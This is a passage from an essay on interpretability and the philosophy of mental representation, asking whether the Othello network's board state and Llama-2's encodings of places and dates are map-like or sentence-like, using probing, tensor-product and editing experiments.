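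The two-step account fits the second half of the game less well. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From around move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then, and most of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to rely on simpler cues, such as whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it. The network still uses the board late in the game, since edits to positions after move 30 reduced average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of predicting moves.

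These results leave open whether the network builds its representation of a position from reusable parts. The linear probes would succeed if it did, but they would also succeed if the 192 features had unrelated labels. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) report that they can recover the probes' directions from separate vectors for squares and colours.

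It is also unclear whether the network tracks flips with a single set of rules that covers the whole board or with many narrower rules that together give the right answer in most games, since either could produce almost perfect legal play. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that the board organises everything such networks learn. When researchers trained Othello networks further on small sets of examples from new tasks, the networks did not generalise as would be expected if they relied on the board state.

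## Whether the board state is a map or a set of sentences

The Othello network encodes who owns the disc on each square and uses that information to predict legal moves, but it could store this information in more than one format. Suppose D4 holds a disc belonging to the player about to move and E4 holds one belonging to the opponent.

The network might hold a list of 64 independent claims, one per square. Its state for "D4 is mine" would then have nothing in common with its state for "D4 is theirs" or "E4 is mine". Alternatively, it might hold a map, in which relations among the states for squares stand for relations among the squares themselves. The state for D4 would then be closer to the state for its neighbour E4 than to the state for H8 in the corner. Or it might build each claim from two reusable parts, one for the square and one for its colour ("mine", "theirs" or "empty"). "D4 is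 mine" would then share its square part with "D4 is theirs" and its colour part with "E4 is mine". A map could also have reusable parts, so the last two possibilities are compatible.

### Why 192 directions do not settle the format

A linear probe for the board has 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. We could rename the squares at random, so that the directions for D4 became the directions for G7, and every direction would work as well as before.

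Critics can therefore object that the board format comes from the probe, which has one output per square, and not from the network. Similarly, a person filling in a form with 64 boxes will give 64 answers whether she works from a photograph of the board, a written description or a list of moves. The objection applies to the inference from "we can decode a board" to "the network holds something board-like". It does not cast doubt on whether the network contains the information or uses it, which the editing experiments support.

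A programmer could assign a random list of 512 numbers to each of the 192 combinations of square and state, and encode a position by adding up the 64 lists that apply to it. By design, this code would be a set of independent claims. A linear probe could still recover every square, because 192 random lists of this length are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The programmer could also edit one square by subtracting its current list and adding another. The success of linear probes and edits on the Othello network is therefore compatible with a code that has no board-like structure.

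### Binding colours to squares

If the network builds its claims from parts, it needs a way to record which colour goes with which square. Adding the vectors for D4, E4, "mine" and "theirs" would not be enough, because the total would be the same if the two discs swapped places. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same problem using the example of John loving Mary and Bill hating Sally.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying before adding. Each slot, or role, has a vector, and so does each possible occupant, or filler. The tensor product of two vectors contains every product of a number from the first and a number from the second. Adding these products gives a single representation of the whole structure:

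B = Σ r_s ⊗ f_y(s)

Here r_s is the vector for square s, and f_y(s) is the vector for the colour on that square.

Let D4 be (1, 1), E4 be (1, −1), "mine" be (2, 1) and "theirs" be (1, 3). We bind a colour to a square by multiplying the colour's vector by the square's first number to get one row, and by its second number to get another.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| D4 with "mine" | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
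| E4 with "theirs" | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| Sum | (3, 4) | (1, −2) |

To recover the colour of D4, we multiply each row of the sum by the corresponding number for D4 and add the results. This gives (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2), which is twice "mine". The same steps with E4's numbers give (3, 4) − (1, −2) = (2, 6), which is twice "theirs".

If the two discs change places, the sum has the rows (3, 4) and (−1, 2). The first row is unchanged because it adds the two colours. The second row changes because it subtracts the colour on E4 from the colour on D4. A system that can form one of these positions by this method has everything it needs to form the other, so the method provides the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

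The recovery is exact because the vectors for D4 and E4 are perpendicular. If they overlapped, the same calculation for D4 would pick up some of E4's colour. Linearly independent vectors still allow exact recovery with different multipliers, but exact recovery becomes impossible in general once there are more squares than dimensions. Smolensky says the representation then "saturates gracefully", meaning that errors grow gradually.

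### A probe with shared parts

Lee and colleagues built a probe that carries out this recovery step on the Othello network. It multiplies an activation by a matrix M to produce a binding matrix B with 52 rows and two columns. It then scores each combination of a square s and a colour c as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

where r_s now has 52 numbers and f_c has two. Training sets M, the 64 square vectors and the three colour vectors. All the squares share the same colour vectors, whereas a linear probe has a separate direction for every combination.

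This probe was 99 percent accurate on activations from the seventh of the network's eight layers, the same as a linear probe. It uses 56,582 numbers, while the linear probe uses 192 × 512 = 98,304. The smaller total consists of 64 × 52 = 3,328 numbers for the squares, 3 × 2 = 6 for the colours and 52 × 2 × 512 = 53,248 for M.

Most of this saving comes from a redundancy in the softmax, not from shared parts. Adding the same amount to all three scores for a square leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a linear probe needs only two directions per square. That would take 128 × 512 = 65,536 numbers, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the saving. The same redundancy explains why two numbers are enough for each colour vector. In the trained probe, one dimension separates empty squares from occupied ones and the other separates "mine" from "theirs".

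Lee and colleagues checked whether a general compression method would do as well as their probe. They used truncated singular value decomposition, which approximates the 192 directions as mixtures of a smaller number of basic ones. With 80 basic directions, it uses about as many numbers as their probe but is only 85 percent accurate. With 120, it is 99 percent accurate but uses about one and a half times as many numbers. This favours the version with shared parts, although the comparison is a little uneven, because they trained their probe for accuracy while the decomposition only minimises the distance from the original directions.

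Lee and colleagues could also recover the linear probes from their own probes. Multiplying out M, a square vector and a colour vector gives a single direction of 512 numbers, and they compared this with the direction of a separately trained linear probe. When each square vector had 64 numbers, the match was almost perfect. But with that many dimensions each square can have its own axis, so we can rewrite any set of linear probes in this form. The result with 56 numbers is more informative, because some squares then have to share axes, and the directions were still very similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure, but they do not claim that the network itself represents the board with tensor products.

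In one of their controls, they encoded real Othello positions with a random vector for each combination of a square and a colour, as in the programmer's code above, and trained the same kind of probe on the result. That probe was also 99 percent accurate, although the code had no separate vectors for squares and colours. High accuracy therefore does not show that the Othello network represents positions by combining shared square and colour vectors.

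A probe only has to account for the information in the activation that is relevant to the 192 answers. McCoy (2025) describes a more demanding test of whether networks form tensor products without being designed to, in which researchers train a tensor product representation to approximate the network's own representation. If this approximation succeeded for the Othello network, it would be better evidence that the structure is in the network and not just in the probe.

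### The arrangement of the square vectors

The best evidence for something map-like comes from comparing the 64 square vectors with one another. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the vectors most similar to its own. About 60 percent of these belonged to squares that touch that square on the board, and most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

They then grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they were. For the Othello network, this grouping explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar the vectors were. It explained 24 percent for the random code and 3 percent for another control, in which each square's colour was random and independent of the others.

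The random code contains no geometry, so the 24 percent must come from the training method and the positions themselves. Discs flip in lines, so the colours of nearby squares tend to be related, and this can affect the results of a probe with too few dimensions. The higher figure for the Othello network suggests that its activations also contribute. Even so, the similarities may reflect the lines along which players capture discs as well as distance on the board.

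The arrangement also seems to depend on how many dimensions the probe has. In another version, Lee and colleagues used separate vectors for rows and columns. When each vector had eight numbers, enough to give every row its own axis, the row vectors were nearly perpendicular, so a row was about as similar to a distant row as to the next one. The board-like arrangement may therefore appear only when the squares' vectors have to overlap, with neighbours overlapping most.

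Another difficulty is that the factorisation is not unique. We can stretch the square vectors along one axis and adjust M to compensate, which changes the angles between them but leaves every score the same. Comparing the network with controls makes it less likely that the geometry is an accident of training, but does not show that the network has vectors for squares.

### Can a process respond to parts that are not there?

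Fodor and McLaughlin raised the problem of uniqueness in 1990 as an objection to Smolensky. Many different sets of vectors add up to the same total, so they asked why one set should count as its parts. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that we could also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but that words are the right units because the system works with words. By the same reasoning, if a network binds particular vectors together and can separate them again, those vectors are the right units.

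This is a good reply for a network that an engineer designed to use tensor products. But nobody chose the vectors in the Othello network, so we need evidence that its later steps treat squares and colours as units.

Fodor and McLaughlin's main objection was that a process can respond only to parts that are present. The sum in our example, (3, 4, 1, −2), contains neither (2, 1) nor (1, 3), the vectors for the two colours. Aydede explains in *Language of Thought* that Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that parts missing in this way could not cause anything. On this view, the vector would at most represent a structure without having one.

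Smolensky answers that the same state is correctly described as a pattern of activity at a lower level and as a symbolic structure, with fillers bound to roles, at a higher level. In his 1990 paper, he treats operations on these structures as mathematical relations between whole patterns, so a network can operate on a structure without taking it apart piece by piece. Fodor disagreed in his 1997 paper, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work*.

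Aydede points out that Fodor and McLaughlin never proved that a process cannot respond to structure of this kind. Whether one can is an empirical question, and experiments that edit a model's representation of the Othello board help to answer it.

Suppose we want to change D4 from "mine" to "theirs" in our example. Subtracting "mine" from "theirs" gives (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). Binding this difference to D4 gives two rows of (−1, 2), and adding them to the original sum gives (2, 6) and (0, 0). If we now recover the colour of either square, we get (2, 6), which is twice "theirs", so D4 has changed and E4 has stayed the same.

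Lee and colleagues made edits of this kind on 1,000 positions held back from training. In each position, they chose an occupied square at random and either gave its disc to the other player or removed it. They calculated the change in B, converted it back into a change in the activation, and added that change in every layer at the latest move. They counted a move as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1 percent. After the edits, the network's predictions had almost no errors against the legal moves on the new board, even when several squares were edited at once. They searched for the best edit strength separately for each position, which gave the method its best chance of success.

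The edits show that a component of a vector can have its own effects without appearing as a separate item. A boat in a diagonal wind drifts sideways because of the wind's sideways component, even though there is only one wind. If Fodor and McLaughlin meant that nothing could respond to such a component, the Othello network is a counterexample.

However, Lee and colleagues found that edits with ordinary linear probes also reduced the errors almost to zero. Those edits add a single direction for "D4 is theirs", which need not have any parts. Both kinds of edit show that the network responds to the claim that D4 is theirs, but neither shows that it responds to "D4" and "theirs" separately, which would be needed to show that it processes the claim by its constituents.

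A better test would leave out one combination of square and state, such as F5 and "theirs". Researchers could estimate the vector for F5 only from positions where F5 is empty or "mine", combine it with the "theirs" vector estimated from other squares, and check whether the result edits F5 correctly. This would resemble Evans's test of whether someone who learns a new name can use it with every predicate she already understands.

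The four centre squares offer a natural version of this test. They are never empty, so the network has never needed to represent "D4 is empty". When Lee and colleagues plotted a binding matrix, most squares formed clusters by colour, but these four were outliers. Lee and colleagues do not report separate results for edits that empty a centre square. If such edits fail, "empty" may not be an independent part that can combine with any square.

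### Applying the tests of format

If the network uses something like these square and colour vectors, we can apply the five tests of format to them. The probe determines some of the results in advance.

In the board state, the same three colours can combine with nearly every square. This resembles role-filler independence, one of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues associate with a language of thought. But colours combine only with squares, just as markers on a map combine only with locations.

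*Does order matter?* Swapping the colours on D4 and E4 changes what the state represents, just as swapping the church and station markers on a town plan changes what the plan represents. The code has no relation that gives two squares different roles, as "loves" does for Bob and Mary in "Bob loves Mary". A square and a colour do have different roles, like a subject and a predicate, but so do a location and a marker on a map.

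In Lee and colleagues' probe, the board is a flat sum. Tensor products can also be nested, because a bound vector can fill another role. Aydede describes building a vector for "loves Mary", binding it to the role of predicate in "John loves Mary", and then binding that whole sentence to the role of left-hand side in an "and" sentence. The probe has only one level of binding, so it could not have found nesting if the network had any, which makes the flat sum weak evidence for a map.

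*How do updates spread?* Othello pieces change colour but never move, so this test is less informative here than it is for landmarks. Changing one square takes one edit, and later layers then compute the new legal moves. Both a map and a list of each square's colour would behave this way. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, which is a possible sign of separate records. If the network stores this information separately, an edit that restores D5's old colour could leave behind the record that D5 has just flipped, and the two records would conflict as two sentences can.

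The code has no evident part for "not", "or" or "every". It treats "empty" as a third colour rather than as a negation. The network still seems to perform logical operations when it uses the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that simple rules can describe the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. A typical rule is that a particular square is empty, the next on the diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine". A neuron can have several such rules and respond if any of them holds. But a mechanism can compute "and" or "or" without having a symbol for either. Fodor made the same distinction when he said that a chess program can follow a rule without representing it.

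The board-state representation has no nesting or logical operators, which is true of a map but equally true of a list of 64 simple sentences such as "D4 is mine". To favour a map over such a list, we would need evidence that the representation's layout affects what the model computes.

### Does the network use the layout?

The vectors for neighbouring squares may be similar without the network using that similarity. In the same way, someone could file the cards for neighbouring towns side by side but always find each card by its number, so that rearranging the cards would make no difference to her.

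The rule-based neurons suggest that the Othello network may also work without the resemblance. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two three-square patterns, either of which would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that responded to one of them. The move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 5.8 percent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 1.5 percent of cases where the other pattern did. Outside the middle of the board, the figures were 7.7 and 0.76 percent. The effect was usually incomplete, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

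If the network relies on neurons like these, the fact that three squares lie on a diagonal is built into its connections. We could scramble the square vectors, change the connections to match, and get the same predictions. However, the researchers described each neuron in terms of the state of individual squares, the latest move and the latest flips. If a neuron responded to a more general pattern, such as any disc of "theirs" beside any disc of "mine", their method could have revealed it only as a collection of particular cases. The objection that the probe imposes its format also applies here.

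A more direct experiment would remove the component that each square's direction shares with those of its neighbours, while keeping enough to identify the square. If the network still predicted legal moves, the similarity between neighbours would probably be a by-product of training. If it began to confuse lines of neighbouring squares, that would be evidence that it uses the layout. Lee and colleagues leave the relation between their structure and the network's mechanisms to future work.

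A defender of maps could answer that the layout is in the weights, since Camp does not require a map inside a computer to be laid out in space. The weights could be like a printed town plan, and the activations like pins stuck in it. This is a reasonable way to extend the idea of a map, but the weights would have to contain more than a large set of rules about particular lines. If each rule is separate from the others, the weights are at least as much like a list of sentences about which squares lie in a row as they are like a map.

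### What a board game cannot test

Othello is useful for this research because anyone can work out the true board from the moves. But this also makes it a poor test of whether networks use maps rather than sentences. In every position, each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty, so a map can represent everything about the position. The network never has to represent that one of two squares is occupied without representing which one, or that every disc of a certain kind has some property.

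Training rewards a network only for better predictions, and using symbols for "or" and "every" to represent an Othello board would do little to improve them, even in a network that could develop such symbols. Finding a map-like state and no such symbols in a game that suits maps therefore doesn't show that networks lack sentence-like representations elsewhere, or that belief in general is map-like. Knowing exactly how the network represents each square would not remove this selection problem.

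The test would be fairer if the lists in the training data sometimes hid White's first move. After Black plays E3, White can play D3 and flip D4, play F3 and flip E4, or play F5 and flip E5. A flat sum could give each of the three new discs and each of the three flips a weight of one third. But those weights wouldn't rule out a position in which White played D3 and flipped E4, which is impossible. To predict the next legal moves well, the network would have to track which flip goes with which disc. It could do this by holding three weighted boards, like the robot that assigns probabilities to several maps, or by developing something closer to a logical "or".

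## Maps of places and dates in language models

Language models learn from text about real places and events. The text does not arrange them on a grid, and much of its content could not be shown on a map. A map would therefore be more surprising inside a language model than inside an Othello network.

### Coordinates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's pretrained Llama-2 language models. They gave a model one name at a time, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", and saved the activation at the end of the name. They then trained linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude, or a date, from that activation.

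Let each row of A be the activation for one name and each row of Y its true coordinates. The probe is the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term measures the probe's error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names held back from training, using explained variance, or R². A probe scores 1 if it is always right, 0 if it does as well as always guessing the average, and below 0 if it does worse.

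| Names | Probe predicts | Number of names | R², 7 billion weights | R², 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Coordinates | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | Coordinates | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | Coordinates | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
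| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for a place's coordinates before naming it made almost no difference, so the model seems to encode a rough location whether or not the text requires one.

### What words and spelling already supply

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something that reflects the real world, and took their results as evidence for the latter. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much the statistics alone could account for.

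The check uses static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of 300 numbers summarising which other words it tends to appear near. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the result. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, even though no network had processed the names.

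These vectors contain clues to location because texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while the names of western places had vectors closer to those of American universities such as "purdue". Together, such words give a good idea of a place's longitude, though none of them refers to it directly.

Averaging word vectors gives two places with the same name the same vector, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which capture the associations of one particular place or person. On the names they covered, the article vectors scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for years of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for the smallest Llama-2 model. This comparison favours the article vectors, since the researcher specifies which place is meant and the datasets draw on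 Wikipedia. Llama-2 was also much more precise, with half of its predictions falling within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors. Still, fixed associations can evidently produce most of the score.

Spelling alone also predicts places and dates surprisingly well. Garg applied the floor-and-headroom method to all six datasets, setting the floor using only the sequences of two to four characters in each name. A program can learn from these, for example, that a name ending in "-ów" is probably Polish. The floor was 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.60 for historical figures. For world and US places, Llama-2's probes still recovered between 63 and 77 percent of the headroom above the floor, so the model adds most of the information that spelling leaves out.

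For New York City, by contrast, spelling reached 0.33, probably because many names contain a borough or a number. The largest model's score of 0.36 is within the margin of error of the spelling score, and the smallest model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities, but these scores give no evidence that Llama-2 has one. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) later tested other models by grouping their hidden states for points across cities such as London by similarity, without using the points' coordinates. When the models worked from a text representation of the city, the groups for Qwen and Gemma broadly followed proximity, with some fragments near their boundaries, but the groups for GPT-OSS did not form coherent areas.

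For songs, films and books, a probe using only the spelling of the names scored just 0.16, and the probe on the largest model achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement over that score. Of the six datasets, this one gives the clearest sign of information beyond what is in the names themselves.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark identified a way in which a probe could produce a good map from a model that had none. Suppose the model has a feature x_c for each country c, equal to 1 if a place is in that country and 0 otherwise. If L_c is the average latitude of country c, a linear probe can predict

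latitude = Σ L_c x_c

If a model represented only which country each place is in, a probe would put every French place at about 47 degrees north and every Spanish place at about 40. The probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

Barenholtz calculated that a program given each place's country, which always predicts the average position of the training places there, would reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model's score. Using only the century in which a person died gives an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places. Even a near-perfect score on these datasets would therefore not require a map or a timeline.

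We can tell a map from a list of countries by comparing places within one country. A scale map that puts France in the right place relative to Spain must also give French towns positions, so it shows whether Lille or Marseille is further north. The list of countries gives both towns the same position.

Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true positions and measured the correlation between the remainders. Predictions that captured only each place's country would score 0, and a perfect map would score 1. The smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe, a set of static word vectors, scored 0.06 and 0.05. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country, which removes all detail within countries, raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The correlation for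 the order of deaths within a century was lower still, at 0.12.

This is evidence against an accurate metric map, which would have to get the distances and directions between towns in one country right. It is weaker evidence against a blurred map. Half of Llama-2's errors are larger than about 760 kilometres, and Lille and Marseille are only a little over 800 kilometres apart. A map with errors that large would put most countries roughly where they belong but still scramble the towns inside them. We would expect a blurred map to do better in large countries than in small ones, but the pooled correlations do not show whether this happens.

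Defenders of the map can also cite another of Barenholtz's results. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function of country membership could predict, then trained new probes on what was left. Their overall R² was about zero, but their correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. So the activations contain more information about where places lie within a country than the original probe extracted, probably because these details have little effect on the overall accuracy of a probe for the whole world. Some of this information is also in the word vectors, since removing what they could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

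The US dataset, which Barenholtz did not analyse, is also relevant because all its places are in one country. Probes trained on it reached 0.80 to 0.86, but the same objection applies at a smaller scale, since the probe could be adding up features for states instead of countries.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one state or country and tested them on the missing places. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 50 percent. With the largest model, leaving out a state raised this error from 12 to 19 percent, and leaving out a country raised it from 7 to 16 percent. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. A probe that relied only on separate features for each country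 would have no way to get the direction right.

Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model could have features for regions that cross borders. They guess that the model uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh" and locates a place by combining the nearest of a set of reference points, at several scales. Such a mesh could do everything a map does if it were fine enough, but a coarse one would be little better than a list of countries.

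When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, Llama-2's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average, and the word vectors also failed.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses only a few examples, which avoids supplying the geography through thousands of labels. The method subtracts the vectors of examples at one end of a scale, such as the earliest speeches in a collection, from those at the other end, then ranks other texts by how closely they align with the difference. The paper reports that this recovers meaningful orders in time and space. The method doesn't need a trained probe, but the results could still reflect vocabulary, because the words in speeches also change over the decades.

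### Why word statistics can have the shape of a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a method that sees only words could arrive at the geometry of space and time. They assume that how often two place names appear together depends on the distance between the places, apart from how common each name is. If P_i and P_j are the frequencies of two words, and P_ij is the probability that they appear near each other, the assumption is

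P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij)

where d_ij is the distance between the places and C is some function of distance. The same formula applies to months and years, with time in place of distance. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount along the calendar or across the map leaves their association unchanged.

Word-vector methods choose vectors so that the dot product of two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries, approximates how strongly the words are associated. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce every association exactly:

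| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 1, 0) |
| Summer | (1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, 0) |
| Winter | (1, 0, −1) |

For example, spring and summer give 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1, and spring and autumn give 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The first entry is the same for all four seasons. The other two put the seasons around a circle in the right order, although the method's only input was a table of associations.

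Those two entries are the cosine and sine of each season's angle on the circle. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that, under translation symmetry, the main components of the vectors are waves, and that for typical data the longest waves are the strongest. Months form a circle, while years form an open curve because they do not repeat. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest components vary slowly across the country, and Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in word vectors and in language models.

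A weighted sum of such waves, with different lengths, can approximate a straight line, which would explain why linear probes can recover coordinates even though the underlying shape is curved. With r components, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces to Llama-2's activations for release dates and US places, which may suit this geometry better than single directions.

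The pattern does not depend on direct associations between the words that form it. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle. The use of words like "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, so each month's associations with such words are enough to place it on the circle.

The theory also suggests a possible explanation for the failure on whole continents. Suppose a model encodes position x partly as sin(x). Near zero the two are almost equal (sin(0.5) is about 0.48), so a probe trained there would use sin(x) as its estimate of x. At x = 3, its estimate would be about 0.14. The probe would fail badly outside its training range even if the model's layout was perfectly orderly. Barenholtz's result may therefore be due as much to the limits of linear extrapolation as to Llama-2's representations.

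The theory is limited because its proofs cover word vectors, whereas language models also use context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when context makes the meaning clear, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer, which a theory of word statistics alone would not predict.

This account supports Barenholtz's view that decoding coordinates requires nothing beyond associations between words. Someone who thinks the models contain maps can reply that if the associations depend on distance, a compressed record of them is also a record of distance, just as a cartographer can draw a good map from travellers' reports alone. On this view, the static word vectors contain a crude map too. This seems right about the correspondence between vectors and places. But a correspondence that no process relies on would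 not give a system beliefs about places, so the difference between the word vectors and Llama-2 may lie in whether later processing uses the coordinates. Barenholtz does not deny that language models have world models, only that decoding can establish that they do.

### Evidence that the model uses location

Some individual neurons in Llama-2 track latitude, longitude or date. Gurnee and Tegmark found them by looking for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held this neuron's activity at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. For comparison, they also held nine other neurons from the same layer at fixed values.

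They also set single neurons to zero and looked for the text where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, this text was mainly descriptions of climate. For another, it included several sentences whose correct last word was "Europe", such as one about Mount Etna.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a more direct intervention, in which researchers moved a model's activation for a city along the directions for latitude and longitude. Moving it away from the city's true position made the model worse at completing a sentence about which country the city is in.

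These experiments are good evidence that the models use information about location. They do not show that the models use it as a map, because a list of regions could also supply climate, continent and country. A more informative experiment would slightly shift the model's representation of a city's latitude, keeping the city within its own country, and check whether the model changes its answers about which other cities lie to the north.

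### One place at a time

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled a recognisable map of the world from the probes' predictions. They ran each name through the model separately, read two coordinates from each activation and plotted the results together. The activations for Paris and Cairo came from different runs, so no single state in the experiment had to represent both. In the Othello network, by contrast, one activation encodes the contents of all 64 squares.

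For each name, the probe therefore finds something more like an entry in the index of an atlas, which lists places with their coordinates, than a region of a drawn map. According to Pratt's theory, a map is itself such a list. As with the ten landmarks, the list can behave like a drawn map if the system can compute distances and directions from it. But to show that Llama-2 can do this, researchers would have to give it two or more places together.

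As with the Othello network, a defender could say that the map is in the weights and that each name makes the model retrieve one point from it. This view has some support. A single probe works for tens of thousands of names, so their activations share a coordinate system that the model, not the researcher, must have made possible. The system also covers different kinds of place. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out all the places of one type, such as natural landmarks, the largest model's error on that type rose only from 11 to 15 percent. But an index also uses one coordinate system for towns and lakes, so a shared system isn't enough to show that the model contains a map.

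The tests of format give little help with activations for single names:

- Latitude can combine with many kinds of name, which fits a marker that has a location as well as it fits a subject that has a predicate.
- There is nothing to reorder or nest when the input is one name.
- Moving Paris in one run cannot affect where Cairo is in another, so updating within a shared layout is untestable.
- The probe always returns one exact point, even if the model leaves the position open. If the activation for "London" were halfway between those for the cities in England and Ontario, a linear probe would put London in the Atlantic.

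The findings are equally compatible with a map and with a large set of stored facts like "Paris is at 49 degrees north and 2 degrees east".

### Several objects in one text

A text that describes a layout is a better test, because the model has to work out where objects are from the text and can represent several of them in the same run. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. The main model was a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters.

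Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this is not very informative, since a program that searched the sentence for the word "above" would do just as well. The geometry of the relations' directions is more interesting. Tehenan and colleagues extracted a space of a few dimensions from these directions. In that space, opposite relations had roughly opposite directions, and adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave a direction only 7 degrees from the one for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activation the angle was 67 degrees, so this geometry describes only a small part of what the activation contains.

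Tehenan and colleagues then added a relation's direction to the activation at the end of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in 74.3 percent of cases. The match rate was 100 percent for "above", "below" and "left", 79 percent for "right", 62 percent for "in front" and 5 percent for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is several words long, but this does not explain why "behind", a single word, had the lowest rate.

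An edit counted as successful if the model's answer contained the right word. The edit may therefore have worked by making the word "above" more likely, without moving anything in any layout the model represents. Asking the model about a consequence of the move, such as which object something falling from the ceiling would hit, would help rule this out.

Tehenan and colleagues also took a separate vector for each object and projected these vectors onto a plane. The first object's vectors fell into groups that matched its position, with 77.5 percent in the right group, and the other object's vectors formed a mirror image. Both vectors come from the same text, so the model's later computation has access to both. This result is closer to a map than any result from the experiments on single place names.

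But the evidence concerns pairs of objects, and a sentence can also state how two objects are related. Tehenan and colleagues exclude distances from their definition of a spatial world model and do not report whether the model represents three or more objects in one consistent layout.

Three objects would be enough to distinguish two ways a model might store a layout. Suppose the model is given a text in which a cup is above a table and a book is to the left of the cup. Researchers could edit the model's activations to put the cup below the table, then ask where the book is. If the model stores a position for each object, the book should stay where it was, above the level of the table. If it stores the two relations as stated, the book should still be to the left of the cup, and therefore below the level of the table. Finding that the book stayed where it was would rule out a list of only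 the stated relations, but not a list of positions.

Results from other spatial tasks suggest that models may answer inconsistently. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that linear probes only partly recovered positions and directions, with an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the models' answers towards the altered layout, so the models were using the information the probes found. But these representations were fragile and faded in later processing, and the models did not use the same one across tasks.

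## Whether a network holds one coherent map

If a language model represents space differently in different tasks, that is a problem for the view that beliefs are maps, because the parts of a single map have to fit together. Someone can list "Mill Street runs east", "Church Street runs north" and "Mill Street is parallel to Church Street" without noticing the conflict, but nobody can draw all three on one flat map. A network whose states conflict in this way does not hold one coherent map, though it might hold several maps or something closer to a list.

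### What coherence means

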